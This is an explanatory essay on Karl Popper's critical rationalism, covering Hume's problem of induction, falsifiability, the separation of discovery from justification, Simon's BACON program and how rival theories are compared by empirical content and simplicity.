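# Choosing between rival theories in Popper's philosophy of science

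## What problem was Popper trying to solve?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a Viennese philosopher of science who taught at the London School of Economics for over twenty years. His main book on scientific method appeared in German in the mid-1930s as *Logik der Forschung*, and in his own English translation in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. The view he developed there and afterwards is called critical rationalism, which holds that people increase knowledge by making guesses and finding the errors in them, never by justifying them. On this view, a scientific theory starts as a conjecture, with no prior reason to think it true or even probable, and it remains a conjecture however many experiments it passes.

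People ordinarily think that observations support a good theory, such as the theory of gravitation, and that more observations support it more. This is an example of induction, which is reasoning that takes observed cases as support for a general theory or for predictions about unobserved cases. Popper thought that the Scottish philosopher David Hume had shown in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify induction. Most of what is distinctive in Popper's account of science comes from accepting that result in full.

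### Hume's circle and Popper's regress

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), works with an example about bread. The bread I ate in the past nourished me, so I expect the next loaf of the same look and texture to nourish me too. Hume does not deny that everyone makes this step. He wants to know what reasoning, if any, lies behind it, and he argues that there is none:

1. All reasoning is either demonstrative, like geometry, where denying the conclusion produces a contradiction, or it concerns matters of fact.
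2. The step from past bread to future bread assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.
3. Demonstrative reasoning cannot establish this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. One can perfectly well conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt.
4. Reasoning about matters of fact cannot establish it either, because all such reasoning already relies on it. To argue that the future will resemble the past because it always has is to go in a circle.

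Hume's explanation was that habit, not argument, leads us to expect the next loaf to be like the last. Scholars dispute how much he meant to conclude from this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, some read him as doing psychology, describing how we make this inference without calling it unjustified. Popper, like most philosophers, took him to mean that it is unjustified.

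In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book, Popper recasts the circularity in justifying induction as a regress. To get from particular observations to a general law, an inductivist needs a principle of induction that makes such inferences acceptable. This principle can't be a truth of logic, because inductive inferences would then be deductions and there would be no problem of induction. So it must be a universal claim about the world. If experience justifies it, then someone has again inferred a universal statement from particular cases, and that inference needs a second principle of a higher order, which needs a third. Immanuel Kant tried to stop the regress by holding that the principle is valid prior to all experience, but Popper thinks the attempt failed. Calling laws probable rather than true doesn't help, because assigning a probability to a law on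 the strength of observations also requires a principle, which must be justified in turn.

Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* uses Popper's drafts from 1930 to 1933 to explain why he turned Hume's circle into a regress. Circular self-reference was under suspicion at the time because it generates paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", and Bertrand Russell had proposed a language of levels that ruled out such sentences. An opponent might have dismissed Hume's circle as another defective sentence of that kind. In Popper's hierarchy, each principle concerns only statements on the level below, so the difficulty remains without any self-reference.

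The regress depends on the assumption that every inductive inference relies on some general principle. Norton rejects this assumption and holds that the facts of each field warrant the inductions made in that field, so there is no universal rule to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics have doubted whether his own theory manages without general rules. Popper's opponents in the 1930s did share the assumption, so the argument was strong against them.

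### Keeping induction, or doing without it

Russell accepted Hume's criticism and kept induction anyway. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) he argued that we must either accept the inductive principle on its intrinsic evidence or give up justifying any expectation about the future. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he proposed five postulates that, if true, would make scientific inferences probable. One is that events often form causal lines, as when billiard balls collide, so that we can infer something about the rest of a series from one or two of its members. Russell admitted that experience could not make such principles even probable. Norton objects that the postulates were tied to the physics of their day. For example, one denied action at a distance, and quantum mechanics has since made that denial look outdated.

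Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of probability, also thought that Hume could not be answered and that science without induction could not tell its theories from a poet's inventions. His solution was practical. Suppose an event has occurred *m* times in *n* observations. The inductive rule is to bet that its long-run frequency is close to *m*/*n*, and to correct the bet as *n* grows. If the frequency has a limit *p*, the rule will eventually bring the bet within any given margin of *p*, however small, and keep it there. If there is no limit, no method will find one. Reichenbach compared the situation to that of a patient who can be saved only by an operation, if at all.

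Reichenbach himself saw that other rules carry the same guarantee. Adding to *m*/*n* any correction that shrinks to zero as *n* grows produces a new rule that converges on the same limit but can give wildly different predictions in the meantime. Reichenbach chose the uncorrected rule because it is simpler to handle and, he claimed, less risky. His argument was meant to vindicate induction, but it does not rule out the endless rival rules, and critics have raised a very similar difficulty against Popper.

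Popper responded by rejecting induction altogether. Norton calls this the most responsible reaction available at the time, but thinks it was doomed because scientists constantly rely on inductive support. For example, when the US National Academy of Sciences set out the case for evolution, it presented fossils and DNA as evidence supporting the theory.

How far Norton's example counts against Popper depends on which of his claims it is meant to challenge. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, says that his theory of method does not describe what scientists do. He compares two sets of rules, one with a principle of induction and one without, and asks whether the principle is needed. Norton's example doesn't settle that question. But Popper (1953), in *The Problem of Induction*, also makes the factual claim that neither animals nor people ever use any procedure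 like induction, and that the appearance of it is "a kind of optical illusion". The example has some force against this claim, at least until someone shows that the Academy's argument amounts to a list of tests that the theory might have failed.

### White swans and a black one

Popper wants science to accept or reject theories on the basis of observation and experiment. This seems hard to reconcile with Hume's argument that observations cannot justify a law, since a law goes beyond any possible set of them. Popper answers that science accepts laws only tentatively, and that experience can show a law to be false even though it cannot show one to be true.

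The standard example is "All swans are white". Here are the two forms of argument:

- **From agreement (invalid).** If the theory is true, the next swan will be white. The next swan is white. Therefore the theory is true.
- **From conflict (valid).** If the theory is true, the next swan will be white. The next swan is not white. Therefore the theory is false.

With *T* for the theory and *p* for the prediction, the first form goes from "if *T* then *p*" and "*p*" to "*T*". The second, which logicians call *modus tollens*, goes from "if *T* then *p*" and "not *p*" to "not *T*". An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. The first form is invalid, and adding more instances does not make it valid, because after a million white swans the next one can still be black. The second form is valid, so a single false prediction can refute a theory without any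 principle of induction.

The asymmetry is specific to universal statements and is reversed for statements of existence. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Popper treats the laws of science as universal statements, and hence as prohibitions. On this reading, the law of conservation of energy amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine".

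### Falsifiability and falsification

Popper uses the term "basic statement" for the kind of statement that can clash with a theory. A basic statement says that a particular observable event occurs at a particular place and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the form as "There is an X at Y", and one of Popper's own examples is that there is a perpetual motion machine in a certain region of space and time. The class of basic statements contains every conceivable statement of this kind, true or false, whether or not anyone has observed the event it describes. Many of these statements contradict one another.

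A theory's potential falsifiers are the basic statements it rules out, and a theory is falsifiable if it has at least one. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has none, while "All swans are white" has one for every place and time at which there might be a swan of another colour. The swan theory permits a white swan on the lake this morning but does not imply that there is one, because it does not imply that there are any swans.

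Popper defines an empirical theory by what it excludes. He rejects the seemingly simpler criterion that one can deduce particular statements from the theory, because it would count too much as empirical. From "Every occurrence has a cause" and "A catastrophe is occurring here", one can deduce the particular statement that this catastrophe has a cause, yet no observation could contradict the general claim.

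Falsifiability is a matter of logic. Given a theory and an agreed set of basic statements, anyone can work out on paper whether the two could conflict. Falsification is the decision, always open to revision, to treat a theory as refuted by accepted results. If "There is a black swan on the lake" is true, it follows logically that the law "All swans are white" is false. But someone still has to decide whether to accept the report, since the light may have been poor or the bird may have been a goose. *Notes on Popper's Realism and The Aim Of Science*, by iamfilos, reproduces a passage in which Popper imagines a person whom no observation will persuade. Shown a non-white swan, this person replies that it cannot be a swan, since being white is essential to swans.

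Popper concedes that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". When experiments went against Newton, his defenders could always reply, and often did, that the results were unreliable or that the discrepancy would disappear with better understanding. Popper therefore sets conditions for counting a theory as falsified. Scientists must have accepted basic statements that contradict the theory. Since a few stray reports prove little, they must also have found a reproducible effect, described by a modest hypothesis that has itself passed tests. In the swan example, something like "Black swans breed on the rivers of Western Australia" would do, because anyone can go and look. The basic statements that support such a hypothesis are also open to challenge.

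Popper openly acknowledges that his account now goes beyond pure logic. He calls his rules of method conventions and compares them to the rules of chess. One rule is that the game of science has no end, so anyone who declares a theory finally verified has stopped playing. Another is that scientists need a good reason, such as a failed prediction or a more testable replacement, to drop a hypothesis that has stood up to tests. The supreme rule is that no other rule may protect a statement from falsification. Popper admits that value judgements guided his choice of these rules, which he defends by how many problems they help to clear up.

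### How the testing goes

Popper distinguishes four lines along which scientists can test a new theory:

1. **Consistency.** They compare the theory's consequences with one another, looking for contradictions.
2. **Logical form.** They check whether the theory is empirical at all, or whether it is, for example, a tautology that would hold whatever happened.
3. **Comparison with other theories.** They ask whether it would be an advance on what they already have, supposing that it survived its tests.
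4. **Empirical application.** They deduce predictions from the theory with the help of other statements already accepted, and compare these with the results of experiments and practical uses.

Three of the four tests need no new experiment. The fourth is also comparative, since it uses predictions that do not follow from the current theory, and ideally ones that the current theory contradicts. If a prediction fails, so does the theory it follows from. If the predictions hold, the new theory has passed for the time being. Once it has survived severe tests and no rival has overtaken it, Popper calls it "corroborated", which he insists does not mean "probably true". He also says that a good result can "temporarily support" a theory, an awkward phrase given that he has just rejected inductive support. He seems to mean only that nobody has yet found a reason to discard the theory.

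In later work Popper put the whole process into a short scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ stands for the initial problem, TT for a tentative theory meant to solve it, EE for the attempt to eliminate error by criticism and experiment, and P₂ for the new problems that come out of the criticism. The scheme makes it clearer than the list of four tests does that inquiry begins with a problem and ends with another. Inquiry can't begin with a stock of observations, because people need a question before they know what to observe. The scheme also has no stage at which anyone establishes the theory.

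### What is left to choose by

Russell had warned that if Hume cannot be answered, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity", and the lunatic who believes that he is a poached egg is wrong only because he is outnumbered. Popper replies that we can use criticism to distinguish between theories without supporting any of them. Scientists may have accepted counterexamples to Kepler's theory of the planets that do not refute Newton's, and counterexamples to Newton's that do not refute Einstein's. If so, Kepler's and Newton's theories are false but Einstein's may be true, which is a reason to prefer it. Popper replaces the old problem of justifying theories with that of the "comparative goodness or badness" of rival conjectures.

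The example is convenient, however, because the counterexamples rule out all but one theory. Popper notes that there must be many systems whose logical structure is very similar to that of the accepted one, and counterexamples to Newton can't help us choose among theories that all escape them. Nor can passed tests settle the choice by making one of these theories more probable, since Popper has ruled that out. He therefore has to explain what makes one theory preferable to another if nothing is ever supported. He raises the question of preference in section 30 of the *Logic*, in a passage quoted in *More Thoughts on Critical Preference* (2014): "How and why do we accept one theory in preference to others?"

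## Why is inventing a theory kept apart from judging it?

Someone has to think of two theories before anyone can prefer one to the other, but Popper deliberately leaves the invention of theories out of his account of method. Near the start of the *Logic*, under the heading "Elimination of Psychologism", he writes that the act of conceiving a theory seems to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor to be susceptible of it". Psychologism is the mistake of trying to answer a question of logic with facts about how people think.

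Many earlier philosophers had hoped that the way a theory was produced could also justify it. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon gave instructions for arranging observations in tables and working from them towards the underlying natures of things. On this view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, producing a claim by the correct method was the strongest justification it could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* adds that these writers did not expect absolute certainty from their methods, and that people were already judging theories by their consequences in the eighteenth century. Popper could not appeal to this kind of justification, because a method that leads from observations to laws is a form of induction, which he had rejected. On his account, all the judging has to come after the theory exists.

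### Questions of fact and questions of validity

Popper takes from Kant the difference between a question of fact and a question of validity. His argument goes as follows:

1. How a new idea comes to someone is a question of fact, whether the idea is a musical theme, a dramatic conflict or a scientific theory. Psychologists can investigate it.
2. Logic deals with questions of validity. Is a statement testable? Does it depend on other statements, or contradict them?
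3. Nobody can ask these questions about a statement until someone has formulated it.
4. So the logical study of knowledge starts once the idea is there, and its whole task is to examine the methods of testing it.

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A psychologist might want to know why he had that daydream, but a chemist who wants to know whether benzene is a ring will work out what a ring implies and test it in the laboratory. For example, if benzene is a ring, replacing any one of its six hydrogen atoms with chlorine should always give the same compound. The chemist would run the same test however Kekulé had come up with the structure.

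Popper thinks that the belief in inductive logic comes largely from confusing how a theory is invented with how it is judged. Suppose a naturalist sees a hundred white swans and then thinks of the law that all swans are white. This is a fact about how the naturalist got the idea, but people can easily go on to claim that the hundred swans support the law.

Popper also makes the stronger claim that there is no logical method of having new ideas and that every discovery contains "an irrational element". He quotes Einstein, who said that no logical path leads to the most universal laws and that physicists reach them only by intuition, based on something like an intellectual love of the objects of experience. In a popular article of 1919, which Norton quotes, Einstein had similarly written that the researcher selects by intuition among the conceivable theories rather than finding a system of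 ideas in a methodical, inductive way. Popper later denied having known of the article.

Einstein's testimony is weaker evidence than it looks. Norton points out that Einstein used philosophy as it suited his physics, and that carefully selected passages from his writings can make him look like a follower of almost any school. The testimony also falls short by Popper's own standards, because what went on in Einstein's mind is a question of fact, and a physicist's recollections cannot settle it for everyone.

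Popper says that his arguments do not depend on whether anyone can reconstruct the path to a discovery, and the four steps above do not refer to intuition. Even if someone found a reliable method for inventing theories, people would still have to test the theories it produced.

### Discovery and justification

Reichenbach gave the separation its usual names in 1938, when he distinguished the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification". His version was more complicated than the slogan it became. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought philosophers describe scientific thinking, but in a tidied-up form that they can assess by logic. A mathematician's published proof, without the crossed-out pages that led to it, comes close to what he had in mind.

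Popper asked what a "rational reconstruction" is meant to reconstruct. He leaves the moment of inspiration to psychologists. He is happy to call his own theory a reconstruction of the tests by which a scientist afterwards checks, alters or rejects the inspiration, though it gives only "a logical skeleton" of the procedure. This distinction also explains the English title of his book, which is puzzling because it refers to a logic of discovery while the book denies that there is a logic of having ideas. The German title uses the word *Forschung*, which means research.

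Reichenbach and Popper disagreed about what belongs on the justification side of the distinction. Reichenbach held that Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because Einstein saw that the facts already known pointed to it. Without such an inductive connection, he thought, nothing would distinguish a scientist from a clairvoyant who happened to be right. Popper recognises no such connection, before or after a test, so "criticism" would be a better name than "justification" for the half of the distinction he cares about. He does use "justification" in this passage, but as another word for validity.

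The philosopher Jarrett Leplin argues that the distinction between inventing a theory and judging it reflects the normative character of the theory of knowledge, which concerns how a theory should be judged, not what people happen to think of it. Descriptions of how scientists evaluate theories therefore fall under discovery too, even though evaluation comes after invention. Most physicists' acceptance of relativity is a matter of fact, like Kekulé's daydream, and neither fact settles whether the theory in question was right.

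The physicist David Deutsch keeps the separation in a methodology that closely follows Popper's. In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016), he writes that scientific method assumes that someone has conjectured explanatory theories, and "says nothing about how to do that". It requires people who want to improve the theories to look for specific flaws in them and try to correct these with new conjectures. Deutsch adds that finding a flaw takes as much creativity as repairing one. People therefore go on inventing throughout an inquiry, so inventing and judging cannot be confined to separate periods of work. Someone may think of a theory, a criticism of it and an improved version within a minute, but the criticism must still be judged by its content.

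### Does picking a promising idea already use induction?

Reichenbach reviewed Popper's book in 1935. In the English version of the review, *Induction and probability* (1978), he credits Popper with drawing heavily on mathematics and physics but calls his theses "completely untenable". One of his objections, which Norton summarises, concerns how scientists choose which theory to test. When a theory fails, there is a huge range of possible replacements. Scientists dismiss most as unpromising and take up the one that looks best, which for Reichenbach means the one that is most probable given what we know. If he is right, Popper's scientists use induction before they run any tests.

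When a car won't start, a mechanic may check the battery first. Popper can answer the objection by saying that this choice is no verdict on the battery. The mechanic still has to test it, and the order of the checks doesn't change what is wrong with the car. Philosophers now often distinguish between generating an idea, pursuing it and assessing it, the three activities listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Calling an idea promising gives a reason to pursue it, and people can have such a reason without thinking that the idea is true or probable. The mechanic, for example, may start with the battery because it is quick to check.

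Deutsch says that scientists never test the great majority of theories that fit the existing evidence, because they reject them as bad explanations. Such a theory may fail to account for what it was meant to explain, conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or be so easy to adapt that it could account for anything. A critic can make each of these complaints without assigning a probability. Deutsch also doesn't require good reasons for starting on a problem, and accepts a hunch or a wish as enough.

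But quickness and criticism don't explain everything the mechanic does. Suppose that there is a single fault, that the battery is to blame in 60% of such cases and takes two minutes to check, and that a certain fuse is to blame in 1% and takes one minute. Starting with the fuse, these two checks take on average 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98 minutes. Starting with the battery, they take 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4 minutes. In general, with *p* for the probability that a suspect is to blame and *c* for the cost of checking it, the mechanic saves time by checking A before B whenever

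*p*(A)/*c*(A) > *p*(B)/*c*(B).

A mechanic who ordered the checks by cost alone would get the order wrong here. Reichenbach therefore has a point about efficiency, since people who call it sensible to start with one idea rather than another are often relying on an estimate of which is likelier to succeed. A follower of Popper could say that "batteries are to blame in 60% of cases" is itself a conjecture that has survived testing. But this raises Hume's question again, because we still need a reason why the mechanic should rely on that conjecture for the next car.

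The objection shows that scientists judge only the theories someone has pursued, so the best theory may be one that nobody has pursued or even thought of. It does not show that they use induction to judge a theory.

### Is there a logic of discovery?

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson attacked Popper's stronger claim directly. He argued in the late 1950s that scientists arrive at hypotheses by a distinctive form of reasoning called abduction, an idea that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his pattern in three steps:

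1. Someone meets with surprising phenomena.
2. The phenomena would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type *H* were true, because they would follow from it as a matter of course.
3. Therefore there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of type *H*.

Hanson's best-known example was Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, though historians now widely reject his account of how Kepler got there. Many hypotheses would fit Hanson's pattern, because many would remove the same surprise. The pattern also does not describe the moment of invention, since someone must already have thought of *H* for it to appear in the second step. Its conclusion is only that *H* deserves further work. Hanson has therefore described a way of deciding which ideas to pursue, which is compatible with Popper's argument.

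Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found the study of artificial intelligence, is a more serious opponent. Downes (2023), in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, describes him as an early advocate, against Popper, of the view that discovery can be rational. Simon treats discovery as ordinary problem-solving. The solver searches a space of possibilities using heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search without guaranteeing success.

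BACON, a program that Simon and his colleagues wrote, shows how this can work. One of its rules is that if two quantities rise together, it should look at their ratio. Another is that if one rises while the other falls, it should look at their product. It stops when it finds a quantity that stays constant. Here is what these rules do with the distance *D* of a planet from the Sun and the period *P* of its orbit, taking the Earth's values as 1:

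| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and its orbital period, *P*, rise together, so the program takes their ratio. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies *D*/*P* by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant. The program thus reaches Kepler's third law without needing creative intuition at any step.

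Simon says in his 1995 paper *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* that BACON has re-created a dozen or more important discoveries in this way. People can do it too. When researchers gave fourteen college students Kepler's data without saying what the numbers were, four found the law. Historians have also followed individual discoveries in detail, such as Hans Krebs's work on how the body makes urea. Krebs noticed that adding a little of the compound ornithine to ammonia produced a surprising amount of urea. He then found out exactly when this occurred and looked for the mechanism, which is how Simon thinks good scientists generally respond to a surprise.

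Someone else had chosen the two columns of numbers for both BACON and the students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this criticism of the early programs, which could not determine for themselves which data were relevant or what form of law to look for. Kepler had to work out both without help. Simon's answer is that discovery involves several searches, and that scientists also look for observations, instruments and ways of representing the problem. That is plausible, but the experiment with the students doesn't test it, because it started after those searches were over.

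Even so, I don't see how Popper's remark that invention is not "susceptible" of logical analysis can stand, unless "logical" means something very narrow, such as being sure to deliver a true theory. Simon agrees that no method does that, and he says that his advice to scientists improves their chances without guaranteeing even good science. But BACON does have a logical method if that means a procedure that someone can write down, follow and compare with others. Popper's four-step argument doesn't depend on either meaning, so it is unaffected. When BACON prints out that *D*³/*P*² is constant, it has produced a conjecture about all planets from data about a few.

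### When the theorist already knows the answer

BACON kept combining columns until it found a constant, so its law should be expected to fit the planets in the table. Uranus was not in the table. William Herschel discovered it in 1781, long after Kepler's death, and its *D*³/*P*² also comes to 1.00. Most people feel that Uranus supports the law more strongly than Jupiter does. If they are right, judging a theory requires knowing something about how its inventor arrived at it, which makes it hard to keep inventing a theory apart from judging it.

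In the early literature, a consequence of a theory counted as a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and as an accommodation if somebody had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism as the view that predictions are superior to accommodations when we assess theories. Popper can't easily dismiss this view, since he wants new theories to face predictions that do not follow from the current theory.

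Mercury's orbit poses a problem for predictivism if predictivism is read as a claim about whether the theory or the evidence came first. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun moves slowly round, and astronomers had long known that it moves about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the difference. The philosopher John Worrall holds that this supported the theory at least as strongly as any prediction of something unknown, and he asks why the order should matter.

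Norton reports an episode that supports Worrall's point. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 of the 43 seconds. The version of November 1915 gave the right figure. Astronomers already knew that figure in 1913, so a fact known before a theory was proposed can evidently still test it.

Worrall asks whether evidence was used to build a theory, rather than whether it was known beforehand. He says the creationist account of fossils is flawed because the fossils "had to be known" for the creationist to construct that specific version of the theory. Someone who believes that God made the rocks with the fossils already inside can match any fossil record by adding that God put in those fossils. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" when the theorist did not need it to build the theory.

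The simplest mathematical case is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*. Any two measurements at different values of *x* fix *a* and *b*, so a line will always fit them, whether or not the relation between *x* and *y* is really a straight line. Testing whether it is takes a third point, which may lie off the line. Similarly, a polynomial with *n* adjustable coefficients can go through any *n* points with different values of *x*, so testing it takes at least one more point.

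Norton complains that considerations of this kind make a theory's standing depend on its history, when all anyone wants is to see the evidence and assess its strength. His example is the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Experiments kept failing to detect the Earth's motion through it. Suppose someone proposes that the Earth just happens to be at rest in the ether at the moment. On Norton's reading of Popper, this hypothesis is objectionably ad hoc if the proposer knew about the failed experiments, and acceptable if not. Norton thinks the evidence supports the hypothesis poorly in both cases, and that if "cooking up" a hypothesis does any harm, that harm should show up as weak support.

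I think Norton is right about the ether, but a follower of Popper can agree with him without accepting inductive support. The Earth changes direction as it goes round the Sun, so if it is at rest in the ether in March, it should be moving through the ether in September, when physicists can repeat the experiment. This test does not depend on what the proposer knew, though it leaves open what to say about ad hoc rescues that yield no such test. Much of Worrall's point also holds without biographical facts about the proposer. Anyone can count the adjustable constants in a theory and the data needed to fix them, and can see that the creationist's general doctrine does not imply one set of fossils more than another.

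This is close to what some critics of predictivism want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Peter Achinstein argues that predictivism only seems plausible because of other factors, such as how people selected the evidence. In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis starts from the failures of predictivism and tries to lay the foundations of an objective theory of confirmation, which would settle whether evidence can ever confirm the "post hoc monsters" that people build after the fact.

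Sometimes, however, a judge needs information that the published theory does not contain. Suppose a researcher tries 200 unrelated formulas on a set of data, each with a 1 in 20 chance of fitting by accident, then publishes one that fits and discards the rest. The probability that at least one fits by accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. The published formula may look exactly like one that a colleague worked out in advance and tried once, but a reader who knows about the other 199 will rightly take the fit much less seriously as a test. Norton could say that the discarded formulas are simply more evidence, which an inductivist should also take into account, but they are evidence about how the researcher found the theory.

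### How much of the separation survives

Popper's four steps establish that the way a theory was invented does not show it to be valid, but not that its origin is irrelevant to judging it. Even if the invention of a theory is a matter of fact, that fact can affect whether a given result was a real test, as it clearly does in the case of the 200 formulas.

Simon's work suggests that a theory's origin might also matter in another way. If certain search methods improve a scientist's chances of success, then knowing that a theory came from one of them is some reason to expect more of it, before any experiment. Simon calls his theory of good method "an induction from observations about the world". Popper rejects induction, so he cannot count a theory's origin in its favour, as a reader who accepts induction can. Both can still agree that a theory must be tested, whatever its origin.

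## How can rival theories be compared before an experiment?

Popper allows theories to come from any source, including daydreams, so scientists may well have more theories than they can test. He thinks that they can rank some of these before testing them. In "Truth, Rationality and the Growth of Scientific Knowledge", a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he writes that scientists can know that an untested theory would improve on the current one if it passed certain tests. The ranking helps them decide which theory most deserves criticism, but it gives them no reason to believe that theory, and Popper describes every choice between theories as "a risky guess".

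He prefers the theory with more empirical content, meaning the one that rules out more possible observations. Two weather forecasts show what this preference costs. Let *a* be "It will rain on Friday" and *b* "It will be fine on Saturday". The joint forecast, *a* and *b*, rules out everything that either forecast rules out, so it has at least as much content as *a* alone. But it can't be more probable than *a*, because *a* comes true whenever the joint forecast does:

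p(*a* and *b*) ≤ p(*a*).

If the probability of rain on Friday is 0.4, and half of all wet Fridays are followed by fine Saturdays, a forecast of rain on Friday and fine weather on Saturday has a probability of only 0.2. The joint forecast has more content than a forecast for Friday alone, but a forecaster who cares only about being right should predict only Friday's weather. Popper concludes that science cannot aim at both growing content and high probability, and he chooses content.

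However, improbability alone does not make a theory good. A self-contradictory theory has a probability of zero and rules out every possible observation, so Popper must also require consistency. He argues that all universal theories, including the best ones, have a probability of zero. If he is right, Kepler's laws and Newton's are equally improbable, and scientists have to directly compare what each theory rules out.

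### Two ways of comparing content

Popper can't compare theories by counting their potential falsifiers, because every empirical theory has infinitely many. They all have equally many, in the sense in which there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

For Popper, one theory has more content than another if its falsifiers include all of the other's and more. For example, "All planets move in circles" has more content than "All planets move in ellipses". A circle is an ellipse whose two axes are equal, so any orbit that refutes the ellipse law also refutes the circle law, but a planet on an elongated ellipse refutes only the circle law. The circle law has more content because it is more precise. A law can also gain content by covering more things. "All heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in ellipses" rules out everything that the ellipse law for planets does, as well as a comet on an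 egg-shaped path.

Comparing theories by whether one's falsifiers include all of the other's gives no ranking when each has falsifiers that the other lacks. For example, one law might say that all planets move in circles, and another that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses. A planet with an elongated elliptical orbit would refute only the first law, and a comet with an egg-shaped path would refute only the second. The first law is more precise but less general, and inclusion can't determine how much generality a gain in precision is worth.

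Popper's other method is to count the observations needed to refute a theory. A circle has three adjustable constants, two for the position of its centre and one for its radius. Three points therefore determine it, and a fourth can refute the hypothesis that an orbit is a circle. An ellipse has five constants, two for the position of its centre, two for the lengths of its axes and one for their direction. Five points determine it, so refuting the hypothesis that an orbit is an ellipse takes a sixth.

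For example, suppose that astronomers plot a planet's position on a flat chart at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The only circle through these points has centre (0, 0) and radius 1, so if the orbit is a circle, the planet should also pass through (0, −1). If they find it at (0, −0.8) instead, the orbit is not a circle. It may still be an ellipse, because many ellipses pass through all four points, including *x*² + 1.25*y*² − 0.25*y* = 1. A fifth observation would narrow these to one ellipse, and only a sixth could show that this ellipse is wrong too.

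Popper can also use this method where inclusion fails. No circle is a parabola, so neither hypothesis includes the other's falsifiers, but they can still be put in order:

| Hypothesis about the path | Points that fix the curve | Points needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3 |
| Circle | 3 | 4 |
| Parabola, in any position | 4 | 5 |
| Ellipse | 5 | 6 |

The figures hold for points in ordinary positions. Three points in a straight line would refute both the circle and the ellipse, since neither curve contains three such points. It is therefore safer to count adjustable constants than to look for the fewest points that could refute a theory. It also matters why a constant is no longer adjustable. "A circle through this particular point" has only two adjustable constants left, as many as a straight line, but fixing the point just records where one body was. Popper therefore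 distinguishes between narrowing the shape of a curve, which changes the theory, and adding a fact about a particular case.

Popper thinks Kepler owed his success partly to starting with circles. The circle hypothesis was easy to refute, and its clear failure gave Kepler something to work from at a time when even the basis of his calculations was uncertain. Popper admits that Kepler's laws might have been found in another way. The example shows how an easily refuted hypothesis can help, but one case is not enough to establish that starting with such a hypothesis is generally the best policy.

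### Rivals that contradict each other

Scientists most need to choose between theories that contradict each other, but inclusion never ranks two theories that make incompatible predictions, because each has a falsifier that the other lacks. Newton's theory, applied to the known planets, rules out the extra motion in Mercury's orbit that Einstein's theory requires. Observing that motion counts against Newton's theory, and failing to find it would have counted against Einstein's.

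Some of Popper's own examples have this problem. He says that Newton's theory superseded Kepler's because it was "logically stronger", but he also points out that Newton's theory predicts deviations from Kepler's laws, since the planets pull on one another. Kepler's laws rule out those deviations, so Newton's theory can't be stronger in the sense of ruling out everything that Kepler's does and more. It does rule out some things that Kepler's allows, such as a planet keeping exactly to Kepler's ellipse despite the pull of its neighbours. Counting adjustable constants doesn't obviously help either, because Newton's theory isn't a rival hypothesis about the shape of a single curve.

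In a note added to the *Logic* in 1972, Popper says that scientists can compare two theories for testability only if the theories are meant to solve at least some of the same problems. This condition makes it more reasonable to compare Newton's theory with Kepler's, since Newton's answers Kepler's questions about the planets as well as questions about tides and falling apples. But applying the condition requires deciding which questions matter, and a list of potential falsifiers doesn't settle that.

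### Simplicity without beauty

When measurements lie close to a straight line, most scientists draw the line and ignore the infinitely many wavy curves that also fit. They usually say the line is simpler. Popper asks why simplicity should count in the line's favour, apart from beauty and convenience. He answers that simplicity, in the sense that matters for knowledge, is the same thing as falsifiability. He says we should value simple statements "because they tell us more" and because we can test them better.

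Popper also applies this to geometry, where the Euclidean hypothesis is both simpler and easier to refute. In Euclid's geometry the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If physicists take light rays as the sides of a triangle, any significant departure from 180 degrees refutes the hypothesis that physical space is Euclidean. In the curved geometry of Bolyai and Lobachevsky, the sum falls short of 180 degrees by an amount that depends on the triangle's size. To refute the hypothesis that space has a particular curvature of this kind, physicists would have to measure the triangle's size as well as its angles.

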